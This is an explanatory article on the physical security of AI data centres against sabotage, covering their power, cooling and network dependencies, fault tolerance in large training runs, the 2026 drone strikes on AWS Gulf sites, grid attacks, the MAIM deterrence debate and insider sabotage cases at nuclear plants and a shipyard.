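# Physical security of AI data centres against sabotage by insiders and outsiders

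## What an AI data centre depends on and what counts as sabotage

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) built for the calculations that AI models need. Companies use these sites to train models and run them for customers. The accelerators need steady electricity, constant cooling and fast links to one another, so someone who wants to stop them can target any of these as well as the chips. Physical security means keeping such people out, detecting what they do if they get in, and limiting the damage. It also covers theft and espionage, but sabotage, which aims to stop or corrupt the computing itself, raises its own problems.

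Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits, listed Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known site at the end of November 2026, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling and other overheads. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2. Any ranking dates quickly because, by Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

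### From the grid to the chip

Electricity arrives over a grid connection. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional data centres typically run below 30 MW and can usually connect to the local distribution network. A site that needs more than 100 MW has to connect to the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances. Getting that connection is often the slowest part of the project. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives usual times of 18 to 36 months for building a data centre and 5 to 10 years for the grid work.

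Transformers then lower the voltage, typically to 480 volts for distribution inside the site, and isolate the data centre electrically from the grid. From there the power goes to the computing equipment, the cooling system and the battery backup.

The battery backup, or uninterruptible power supply, responds within milliseconds when grid power fails. It converts incoming alternating current to direct current, stores energy in batteries, and converts the current back for the machines. In a conventional data centre, it carries the load for only a few seconds, until on-site generators, usually diesel, start up and take over for several hours. Some newer designs add much larger batteries that can run a site for one to four hours. The switch to backup power is automatic, and even a minor grid disturbance can trigger it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a transmission fault in Virginia after which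 several data centres switched to their own supplies, cutting demand on the grid by 1,500 MW at once.

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Older data centres blow chilled air through the server rooms. That works poorly for AI hardware, where a single rack (a cabinet of servers) can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so newer sites pump liquid through cold plates directly on the chips. The cooling equipment runs on the same incoming power as everything else. Temperatures are kept within limits by a building management system, the computers that monitor and control cooling, power and doors.

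Network links matter more in an AI data centre than in an ordinary one, where most traffic runs between a customer and a server. Accelerators that train a model together exchange data constantly. They use direct chip-to-chip connections within a rack and, between racks, a fast network that lets one machine read another's memory without involving the main processor. The largest training clusters no longer fit in one building. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a paper largely from Meta, write that a cluster above 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several. The delay between two GPUs in different buildings is about 30 times that between two in the same rack.

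The accelerators and other processors are at the end of the path and together consume about half the site's electricity. They depend on every earlier stage, so a useful definition of sabotage has to include attacks well outside the computer hall.

### Why a local fault can halt a training run

To train a model is to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over a very long series of small steps. One accelerator would take far too long, so engineers divide the work. *SPARe* (2026), a proposal for making such training tolerate faults, describes the usual arrangement. There are *N* groups of GPUs, and each group holds one complete copy of the model spread across its members. At each step, group *i* processes its own share of the data and computes a gradient $g_i$, which is in effect a list of proposed corrections to the parameters. The groups then combine their results:

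$$g = g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N$$

Every group applies the same combined correction, so all the copies are identical when the next step begins. Engineers call this synchronous training.

Each training step sums the gradients from every group of GPUs, so if one group fails to deliver its gradient, the others must wait. Within a group, each GPU holds a different piece of the same copy of the model, so the failure of one machine typically interrupts the whole group. A fault in one server can therefore idle tens of thousands of working GPUs.

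Large training runs fail often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to 10 minutes, because the job must find replacement hardware, rebuild its network connections and reload its state. When it takes the full 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes are productive, or 44% of the time.

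Checkpoints, saved copies of a training run from which it can restart, limit the damage from a failure. Without one, a failure in the sixth week would destroy six weeks of work. A run with checkpoints loses only the work done since the last save, plus the time to restart. *PHOENIX* (2026), another fault-tolerance design, gives a save every 1,000 steps as an example of traditional practice. If a step takes 20 seconds, roughly the normal figure in Meta's large runs, 1,000 steps last about five and a half hours, and a failure at a random moment destroys, on average, a little under three hours of the whole cluster's work. With a failure every 18 minutes, such a run would almost never reach its next save. The largest runs therefore have to save far more often, and several newer methods keep copies in the machines' own memory. *PHOENIX* saves this way at every step and resumes about 40 seconds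 after a failure.

Whether a failure halts training also depends partly on the system's design. *FailBench* (2026) deliberately crashed single workers under a range of training set-ups. Six configurations stopped completely, while some asynchronous ones, in which machines do not wait for each other at every step, only slowed down. Salpekar and colleagues kept training synchronous but let a failed group drop out and rejoin later, which cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised productive time from 44% to 80%.

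These results are encouraging for a defender, but they mostly concern the loss of a single GPU or server. A power or cooling failure can disable many machines at once, and a design that copes well with losing one machine may cope badly with losing many. A checkpoint saves the run's progress, but if the site has no electricity, the run can resume only when power returns or its owner finds comparable hardware elsewhere.

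### The definition, and what falls outside it

Sabotage is deliberate damage to, or interference with, computing equipment or something it relies on, intended to stop or corrupt the computing. What the equipment relies on may be outside the data centre's fence. Interference still counts as sabotage if it fails, for example because backup power prevents any interruption.

Nuclear security has a much longer literature on sabotage, and its definition is somewhat different. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Radiological sabotage* (2007) counts as sabotage any deliberate act against a plant or one of its components that could endanger the public through radiation. A stopped data centre releases nothing comparable, so sabotage there has to be defined by the act's purpose rather than its possible consequences, and purpose is harder to observe.

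Some writers on AI policy also use "sabotage" more loosely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which states hold back each other's AI progress by threatening to interfere with it. This interference could take many forms, including physical sabotage of a data centre and actions that don't involve a data centre at all.

Theft and spying can look like sabotage from outside, but they have different aims. A thief wants the equipment he takes, and stealing an accelerator stops it from working only as a side effect. A spy wants information and generally prefers that the machines keep running, since a disturbance might give him away. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise names stealing intellectual property and sabotaging AI systems as separate aims of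 hostile states.

A vandal damages property on purpose but has no particular aim regarding what the property does. If he happens to wreck something the computing relies on, the operator may lose as much as it would from sabotage, and the act differs only in its purpose. Protesters who block a gate to win attention are not committing sabotage, but they are if they cut off a supply to stop the machines, whatever one thinks of their cause. Accidents are not sabotage because they involve no intent, though Ron Schouten, in a paper on insider threats for the Nautilus Institute, counts inadvertent acts as part of the threat. His usage is sensible for an operator who wants to prevent every kind of loss, but applied to sabotage it would include a tired technician's mistakes.

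### Insider or outsider, overt or covert, stopped or wrong

An insider is anyone, including a contractor, with authorised access to a site, its systems or its suppliers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has some of the most developed guidance on insider threats. Its *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) attributes the insider's advantage to access to places and systems, authority over tasks and other staff, and knowledge of how the facility works. An insider who lacks one or two of these may still be able to do harm. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely visits the site might be able to issue a false order to it.

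An outsider is a person or state without authorised access, though an insider may help them. Outsiders range from lone trespassers to governments, which is one reason IAPS wants a security standard with progressively higher levels. Outsiders can also attack from a distance without entering the site, and the IAEA has separate guidance on these stand-off attacks.

Industry figures often group insiders and outsiders together. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents to a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data centre professionals, named human threats, "internal or external", as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure. This supports taking people seriously as a risk, but it doesn't show whether insiders or outsiders are the greater concern. The distinction matters because a fence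 does not stop someone with a valid badge.

Sabotage is overt when it is plainly an attack, like the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. It is covert when the saboteur makes it look like a fault or an accident. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the saboteur is known, so a bombing by an unidentified person is still overt. Investigators may later identify who carried out a covert act, but only if the operator first realises that there is something to investigate.

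The remaining distinction is between a loss of availability, in which the machines stop, and a loss of integrity, in which they keep running but give wrong results. Stoppages are obvious, and checkpoints were designed to handle them. Wrong results are harder to detect and trace, even when ordinary hardware faults cause them. Salpekar and colleagues report 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including silent data corruption, in which a machine miscalculates without raising an error. They traced all 37 to seven servers, and the investigations took between several hours and several days each. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values.

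Nobody sabotaged those servers, but the episode suggests how hard deliberate corruption might be to find. Checkpoints also help less against corruption, because if it goes unnoticed for a day, every checkpoint from that day may contain it. The operator then needs an older, sound copy and a way to identify it.

### Four hard cases

*A contractor skips maintenance out of spite.* Contractors are insiders, and skipping maintenance counts as interference if the contractor was responsible for the work and skipped it so that the equipment would fail. This would be covert sabotage, because the breakdown would look like ordinary wear. If he was angry with his supervisor and stopped caring about the work, he neglected his job but did not commit sabotage, though the neglect may be just as dangerous. The maintenance record would look the same in both cases, and the definition depends on his intent, which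 operators often won't know.

An employee who takes a bribe to open a door, knowing that the visitor means to disable machines, commits sabotage together with the visitor, even though opening the door damages no equipment. The IAEA uses almost this example for its "active, non-violent" insider, and distinguishes him from a passive insider, who only supplies information. If the employee believes the visitor has come to steal, he is an accomplice to theft, even if the visitor turns out to have other plans. If the visitor tricked him with a plausible story instead of bribing him, he is what the IAEA calls an unwitting insider, someone exploited without his awareness.

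A former employee whose badge still works is an outsider, because his authorisation ended with his job. He still has an insider's access and knowledge. Classifying him as an outsider makes it clear that the operator failed to withdraw his access when he left. Until it does, any safeguard that relies on the badge will treat him as staff.

An intruder who gets in and only takes photographs has trespassed, and may be a spy, but he has not committed sabotage because he has not interfered with anything. If he later uses the pictures to plan an attack, the visit was preparation for sabotage, and the sabotage begins when he or someone else acts on the equipment or its supplies. A guard who finds him cannot know whether an attack will follow, and so has good reason to respond as though one will.

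## Attacks from outside on data centres and their supply systems

Guards, fences and cameras protect a data centre against intruders on foot, but outsiders have done more damage from the air or by attacking the power supply at places the data centre's owner does not guard. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 are the clearest case of a direct attack. Shootings and arson at substations and power lines have left tens of thousands of homes without electricity. Most of those attackers were probably not targeting data centres, but data centres depend on the same kinds of equipment.

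### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several availability zones with separate power, cooling and network links, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Iranian drones began hitting AWS data centres on 1 March 2026, after US and Israeli attacks on Iran. They struck two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain by landing close to it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres for reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

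The business newsletter EnterpriseAM noted that for the first 24 hours Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire". 404 Media reported that the fire department cut the power to the burning site, including its generators, so backup power could not keep it running.

In Bahrain, AWS's early posts read like reports of an ordinary breakdown. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an automated copy of the company's status page, records when each one appeared. At 05:56 UTC on 2 March, AWS reported increased errors in a single zone. An hour later it mentioned a "localized power issue", which it then expected to take "many hours" to fix, and later "at least a day". At 00:22 on 3 March, more than 18 hours after the first post, it first told customers about a drone. AWS may have known the cause much earlier and had reasons to keep quiet, but for most of a day, customers who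 relied on the status page would have had little basis for distinguishing an attack from a fault.

Much of the damage was indirect. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, "additional water damage" from putting out the fires (statement quoted in Fortune, 2026). Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two. Customers got errors from AWS's basic server rental, file storage and database services, or lost access to them.

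The failures soon affected the public. Tom's Hardware lists three large UAE banks, the ride and delivery company Careem, and the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan among the businesses that reported disruptions. EnterpriseAM's website also went down. Its staff moved it to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand from their own systems.

AWS had designed its regions to survive the loss of one zone, but drones disabled two zones in the UAE at almost the same time. Random equipment faults would rarely do this, but an attacker can choose to hit several sites together. Reliability calculations that assume independent faults therefore underestimate the risk from deliberate attack.

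### Recovery after eight months

The recovery estimates grew from hours to months. On 23 March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, though The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) reported no confirmation of a direct hit. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that AWS told customers on 30 April that restoring operations in both countries would take several months.

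On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (*Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters story in The Times of Israel). It wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes this as permanent data loss. AWS is replacing the UAE equipment and has promised more news about that region "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027.

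Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, another copy of AWS's posts, still listed both regions under "major outage" in mid-November, more than eight months after the first strikes. Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, but AWS's later posts contradict that.

Most customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. After the first zone was hit, AWS advised them to move their applications out of Bahrain, and most did so before the second zone failed. In an undated statement, Amazon said "a large number" were already running their applications from other parts of the world. Customers whose only copy of their data was in Bahrain could not do this. *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company that uses AWS, warned them that there was no way to recover that data.

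Even with checkpoints stored in another country, an AI developer would find the move harder than most of these customers did, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of spare accelerators, while a delivery app can run on ordinary rented servers.

### What is known of Iran's motive

Iran has claimed the attack, but its stated reasons have changed over time. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to identify the role of such centres in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, likewise said it attacked the site because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment.

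This explanation has some basis. Kahn writes that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence functions that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but nobody has shown that the strikes affected that work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that the US keeps its more sensitive government workloads on its own soil, though the strikes may have affected contractors' data and non-operational data.

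Iran's explanation is also odd because it concerned Bahrain, where a drone landed near the building, and not the UAE, where drones hit two buildings directly. Iran may have been aiming at all three sites, or it may have come up with a military reason for the Bahrain strike afterwards, once it knew that Amazon had been harmed. Public statements by a country at war are weak evidence of how it chose its targets.

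The IRGC gave different reasons for later strikes it claimed. It called a strike on an Amazon data centre retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. On 21 July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in response to a US attack on a nuclear power plant that Iran is building. Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, found no response from Amazon, Bahrain or the US. AWS's status page did not confirm the July strike either, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). This is weak evidence against the strike, because the region had been offline since April and a new hit would not have changed its status.

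EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and companies in the Gulf not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that help Iran's enemies. It also reported that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite some delays and much higher insurance costs.

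Drones have also hit data centres outside the Gulf. In autumn 2026, DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reported a drone strike on a data centre in Vladimir belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. A data centre can be damaged in an air raid without being the intended target, so the hit alone does not establish that anyone meant to stop its computing.

### The plot to bomb a data centre in Virginia

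In 2021 Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, but he never got near the building. His is the best-documented plot by a private person against a data centre. According to the US Justice Department, he believed that the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used the data centre's servers, and he hoped to bring down an "oligarchy" he thought was running the country. He told an FBI source that he wanted to "kill off about 70% of the internet".

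A member of the public had reported Pendley's posts on a militia forum to the FBI. An undercover FBI employee posing as a supplier gave him devices that could not explode, and agents then arrested him. He pleaded guilty to attempting to destroy a building with explosives, and in October 2021 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

The evidence of intent is unusually good in Pendley's case, because he stated his purpose repeatedly and then admitted his guilt. His idea of what he could achieve was unrealistic. When Iran's drones damaged three sites, they caused a severe regional outage but left the rest of the internet largely unaffected. Pendley's case provides little evidence of how well the data centre's own security would have worked, because the police stopped him long before he could test it.

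### Shootings and arson on the power supply

Power equipment is often easier to reach than a data centre. Substations, which house the grid's transformers, are numerous and mostly unstaffed, and power lines run for long distances through open land.

On 16 April 2013, someone cut communication cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and gunfire damaged 17 of its transformers. The substation belongs to Pacific Gas and Electric and supplies part of Silicon Valley. Operators prevented a large blackout by rerouting power around the damage, but repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million. US regulators later required grid companies to protect their most important substations.

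Nobody has established who carried out the Metcalf shooting. Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired the federal energy regulator at the time, called it terrorism, while the FBI said it had found no evidence of terrorism. In 2015 a Department of Homeland Security official said there was some indication that an insider was involved. Police had charged no one a decade after the shooting, so it remains uncertain whether Metcalf counts as an attack by outsiders.

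The shootings in Moore County, North Carolina, did far more harm to the public. On 3 December 2022, gunfire disabled two Duke Energy substations and cut off power to about 45,000 homes and businesses. Duke took about four days to restore power fully. The state medical examiner classified the death of an 87-year-old woman who relied on oxygen equipment as a homicide. Two years later, investigators had made no arrest and had not established a motive.

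The grid's ability to reroute power after the damage explains much of the difference between the two cases. Metcalf lost more equipment and took longer to repair, yet almost everyone kept their power because other routes could carry it. In Moore County, the local network had too few alternative routes. It is therefore useful for a data centre's owner to know how many separate power routes lead to the site and whether one attack could cut them all.

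Arsonists attacked Berlin's power network in September 2025 and again in January 2026. The first fire, at two pylons in the south-east of the city, cut off about 50,000 customers, some for around 60 hours. The area includes Adlershof, a large science and technology park, and local estimates put business losses in the tens of millions of euros. The second fire, on a cable bridge in the south-west on 3 January, cut off about 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses, some until 7 January. Later that month, when nobody had yet been convicted of either attack, the German government offered a reward of up to €1 million for information.

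These cases are more closely linked to AI, because people who claimed responsibility in published letters gave it as one of their reasons. In a letter about the September fire, unnamed anarchists objected to the technology park's work on AI, robotics and arms. In a letter about the January fire, people using the name Volcano Group, a left-wing extremist label that others had used for earlier arsons, complained about fossil fuels and AI's energy use. Anyone can write such a letter, and even someone who did light a fire may make their motives sound better than they were. If the letters are genuine, they show that hostility to AI was one motive among several, but not that either group was trying to stop a particular data centre.

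No one is known to have been convicted of the attacks at Metcalf, in Moore County or in Berlin in the periods described here. Pendley was convicted, but he was caught because he talked about his plan beforehand. Researchers therefore know more about the intentions of people who failed than about those of people who succeeded and kept quiet.

### Protests, incidents and warnings in 2026

The clearest incident at a European data centre site in the second half of 2026 was a protest on 6 November, when demonstrators broke into the construction site of a new Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam. Some climbed a crane and set off flares, and others clashed with police, according to The Korea Times' *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (2026). A spokesman for the group Geef Tegengas said they were occupying the site to stop construction. Microsoft said it respected peaceful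 protest but did not condone unlawful or unsafe acts.

A further protest there ended with 150 to 200 arrests on suspicion of trespassing. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reported damage, vandalism and allegedly stolen items among some protesters' belongings. The anti-fossil-fuel group Fossielvrij had apparently planned a peaceful action, but another group joined it and broke through the fences. The reports give no repair cost. They also mention no customers losing service, as would be expected at an unfinished site.

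Occupying a site or blocking a gate is not sabotage, but deliberately wrecking a transformer awaiting installation would be if the purpose was to stop the future data centre from working. The published reports do not say what the protesters damaged or why, and an arrest for trespassing does not show whether they committed sabotage.

Arsonists also attacked a ground station for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in Poland on 23 September. Turkish police later made 85 arrests, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. A ground station is part of a communications network, not a data centre, and the number of arrests does not show how many people a court will find responsible.

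US law-enforcement bulletins in 2026 warned that opponents of AI might attack data centres. At least one included a statement that its issuers had no information about a specific plot. Such a warning can still be reasonable, because the Virginia case shows that a private person can decide to bomb a data centre, and the Berlin letters suggest that anger about AI can contribute to attacks on power lines. But it is a judgement about what might happen, so it should not count as further evidence that attackers are preparing something.

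The civil-liberties objection is that broad warnings encourage police and companies to treat political opposition as an early sign of violence. Opposition to data centres is widespread and mostly lawful. The Korea Times reported about 100 people outside the Polish parliament on the day of the Amsterdam break-in, a dozen at a data centre near Berlin, and more than 1,000 at a demonstration in Milan in October. Many had ordinary complaints about energy, water and public consultation. If police collect the names of everyone at such events, they burden many people who will never damage anything and may discourage some of them from protesting.

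Someone who photographs a substation may be preparing for an attack or for a planning hearing, so a security team that reports every such person will raise many false alarms. Recording specific acts, such as threats, cut fences or attempts to gain access, works better than keeping lists of people with particular opinions.

A shooting in Indianapolis and an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, targeted people rather than data centres. Both incidents are relevant to the safety of officials and AI company staff, but they do not show how vulnerable data centres are.

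### Could states deter each other by threatening sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the vulnerability of AI projects could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear states avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

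Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. A state that was first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop it.
2. Rivals can learn of such a project in time, through espionage or other means.
3. They can disable it fairly easily, with methods that range from covert interference to cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres.
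4. Each state knows that its rivals can do this and believes that they would.
5. A state that tries to get ahead should therefore expect sabotage, and so has reason not to try.

Every step is open to dispute, but the attacks described above bear mainly on the claim that AI projects are easy to disable.

The Gulf strikes partly support this claim. Iran disabled several data centres belonging to one of the world's richest companies, and some services were still unavailable eight months later. Data centres are large and visible, and Kahn notes that they depend on exposed cooling and power equipment outside the server halls. Few private companies have had to plan for missile defence, but Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told the Guardian that Middle Eastern sites might need it.

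*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the US consultancy Gladstone AI, describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The claim rests on interviews, including some with people who have worked in special forces and intelligence. The report responsibly withholds the details, so outsiders cannot check the cost, the chance of success or the repair time. The Gulf strikes make the repair time look plausible for serious physical damage, but they do not support the cost estimate, because a state carried them out with military drones during a war.

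Disabling a data centre may not stop the project that uses it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that sabotage would stop projects reliably enough for deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise similar doubts in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state that expects an attack can spread its computing over more sites, protect the sites better and keep copies of its work elsewhere.

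After the strikes, the UAE began revising plans for a major AI campus, and the options include dispersing the facilities, putting some underground and making them blast-resistant, according to the Reuters report in The Times of Israel. If one round of attacks leads to better-protected sites, later threats to attack them become less convincing.

How much dispersal helps depends on how the project uses its sites. Suppose a developer has four sites and an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each one, with the outcomes independent of each other. These figures are illustrative. If any single site could continue the project alone, the attacker has to disable all four:

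$$P(\text{project stops}) = 0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

If one training run spans all four sites and cannot continue without any of them, the attacker needs to disable only one:

$$P(\text{run stops}) = 1 - (1 - 0.8)^4 \approx 0.998$$

So spreading a training run over several sites can make an interruption more likely while making the loss of the whole project less likely. Training methods that let a failed group of machines drop out, such as the one Salpekar and colleagues tested, reduce the risk of interruption. The calculation also oversimplifies the attacker. In a real war, the same weakness in air defence might expose all four sites, which would raise the chance of losing everything above 41%.

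Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument might hold even if sabotage only delayed a project, provided the delay was long enough, particularly if rivals could strike again during repairs. Underground sites also take years to build, and an opponent could attack them before they were finished. But AWS's customers show that work can move quickly when spare capacity exists, and a government that regarded an AI project as vital could take capacity from less important users. A rival would also have to disable enough of that capacity and keep it disabled.

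The evidence shows that a state with drones or missiles can put individual data centres out of service for months, but MAIM needs a broader premise. No attack so far has tested whether such a state could stop a rival power's AI project when the rival has many sites, good air defences and time to prepare.

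## Sabotage by employees and contractors

Workers with authorised access to a site have caused losses as large as those from many outside attacks. In 2012 a painter at a US naval shipyard started a fire that led the Navy to scrap a nuclear submarine. No comparable case at a data centre is on public record, so most of what researchers know about insider sabotage comes from power stations, warehouses, a shipyard and a sewage system.

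### Willing, coerced and unwitting insiders

The IAEA's guidance lists access, authority and knowledge as the three advantages insiders have, and insiders hold them in very different combinations. A cleaner may walk through a server hall every night and have no authority over anything in it, while an engineer in another city may control the cooling of a building he has never seen. An employer can revoke access and authority within hours, but a former worker keeps his knowledge, which mattered in two of the cases below.

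Insiders also differ in why they act. A willing insider acts out of anger, for money or for a cause. A coerced insider acts because someone has threatened him or his family. In December 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage and forced the men to help steal £26.5 million from the bank's vault in Belfast. A saboteur could apply the same pressure to a data centre technician. It can be hard to tell a coerced insider from a willing one, even after a full police investigation. Prosecutors charged one of the two bank officials as a willing accomplice, and a court acquitted him in 2008.

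Investigators think that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, got in partly through contractors who did not know they were carrying it.

The differences between willing, coerced and unwitting insiders matter to defenders because most warning signs, such as an employee's anger about pay, are signs of willingness. A coerced employee may have been content until the day of the threat, and an unwitting one has nothing to hide, so neither is likely to stand out in an interview or a background check.

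### Two nuclear plants: Koeberg and Doel 4

In December 1982, a contract worker named Rodney Wilkinson bombed the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town, which was still under construction. He was acting for the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting South Africa's apartheid government. He had worked at the plant before, taken building plans from it and offered them to the ANC, which asked him to go back. The reactors held no nuclear fuel, and nobody was hurt. The damage is usually estimated at 500 million rand and the delay at about 18 months, but these figures come mainly from later accounts and are best treated as rough.

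The explosions made the sabotage obvious, and the ANC claimed responsibility. The police still did not catch Wilkinson, who left the country and told his story publicly in 1995. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which could pardon political crimes that people fully disclosed, later granted him amnesty. There is little public information about what the plant changed afterwards. The case shows that an attack can involve both outsiders and insiders, since the ANC chose the target and Wilkinson used his job to get the bombs through the gate.

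On 5 August 2014, someone who has still not been identified tampered with the steam turbine at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp in Belgium. The turbine overheated and was badly damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so no radiation was released, but Doel 4 stayed out of service until December. Estimates of the total cost, including lost electricity, exceed €100 million.

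The operator, Electrabel, soon concluded that the tampering was deliberate, and Belgium's federal prosecutor took over the case. Investigators assumed that an insider was responsible, because few other people could have reached the equipment. That inference is reasonable, but it does not establish who did it, and the motive is also uncertain. Before these questions were answered, Electrabel and the Belgian nuclear regulator tightened security by adding cameras, restricting access further and stopping people from entering some areas alone.

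The investigation also drew attention to a former worker at Doel who had passed his security vetting and later gone to fight in Syria. He had left Belgium in 2012, and nobody has shown any connection between him and the turbine sabotage. But his case shows that a person can change after receiving a clearance.

### Two fires: USS Miami and the Kimberly-Clark warehouse

The submarine USS Miami caught fire on 23 May 2012 while in dry dock at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine. The fire burned for about 12 hours and injured seven people. The Navy first expected repairs to cost about $450 million, but decided to scrap the submarine when the estimate rose to about $700 million the following year.

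Investigators first traced the 2012 fire aboard the submarine USS Miami to an industrial vacuum cleaner, which would have made it an accident. Three weeks later, a second, much smaller fire broke out near the submarine. Investigators questioned Casey James Fury, a 24-year-old civilian painter and sandblaster, who confessed to starting both. He said he suffered from anxiety and had wanted to leave work early. A judge sentenced him to just over 17 years in prison and ordered him to pay $400 million.

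Fury wanted to stop the day's work and probably gave little thought to the submarine, so his fire fits the definition of sabotage only loosely. The case shows how hard it is to estimate the damage an insider might do, because the loss bore no relation to his motive. A security team looking for committed enemies of the Navy would have had no reason to investigate him.

The Navy's reviews focused on fire protection. A submarine under repair has open hatches, temporary cables and much of its firefighting equipment switched off, so the Navy wrote new fire safety rules for ships in that condition. In July 2020 another fire destroyed the USS Bonhomme Richard during maintenance in San Diego, and Navy investigators found that people there had not properly followed those rules. The Navy charged a young sailor with arson, but a military judge acquitted him in 2022, and the Navy failed to prove in court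 that the fire was arson. Ten years earlier, it had at first mistaken the arson on the submarine for an accident.

A more recent case is still only an allegation. On 7 April 2026, a fire destroyed a Kimberly-Clark paper goods warehouse in Ontario, California. The suspect, Chamel Abdulkarim, worked for the distribution contractor NFI Industries, according to the City of Ontario. As many as 20 workers were in the building, and all got out. Officials at first listed Abdulkarim as missing.

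*Inland Empire Man Federally Charged with Deliberately Setting Fires* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California) puts the damage at about $500 million. According to an affidavit it cites, Abdulkarim filmed himself starting the fires, posted the videos and complained that the company did not pay workers enough to live on. If the videos are what prosecutors claim, investigators needed very little detective work to establish that the fire was deliberate. *Charges Filed in Ontario Kimberly-Clark Distribution Center Fire* (San Bernardino County District Attorney's Office, 2026) also credits tips from the public with helping to find him.

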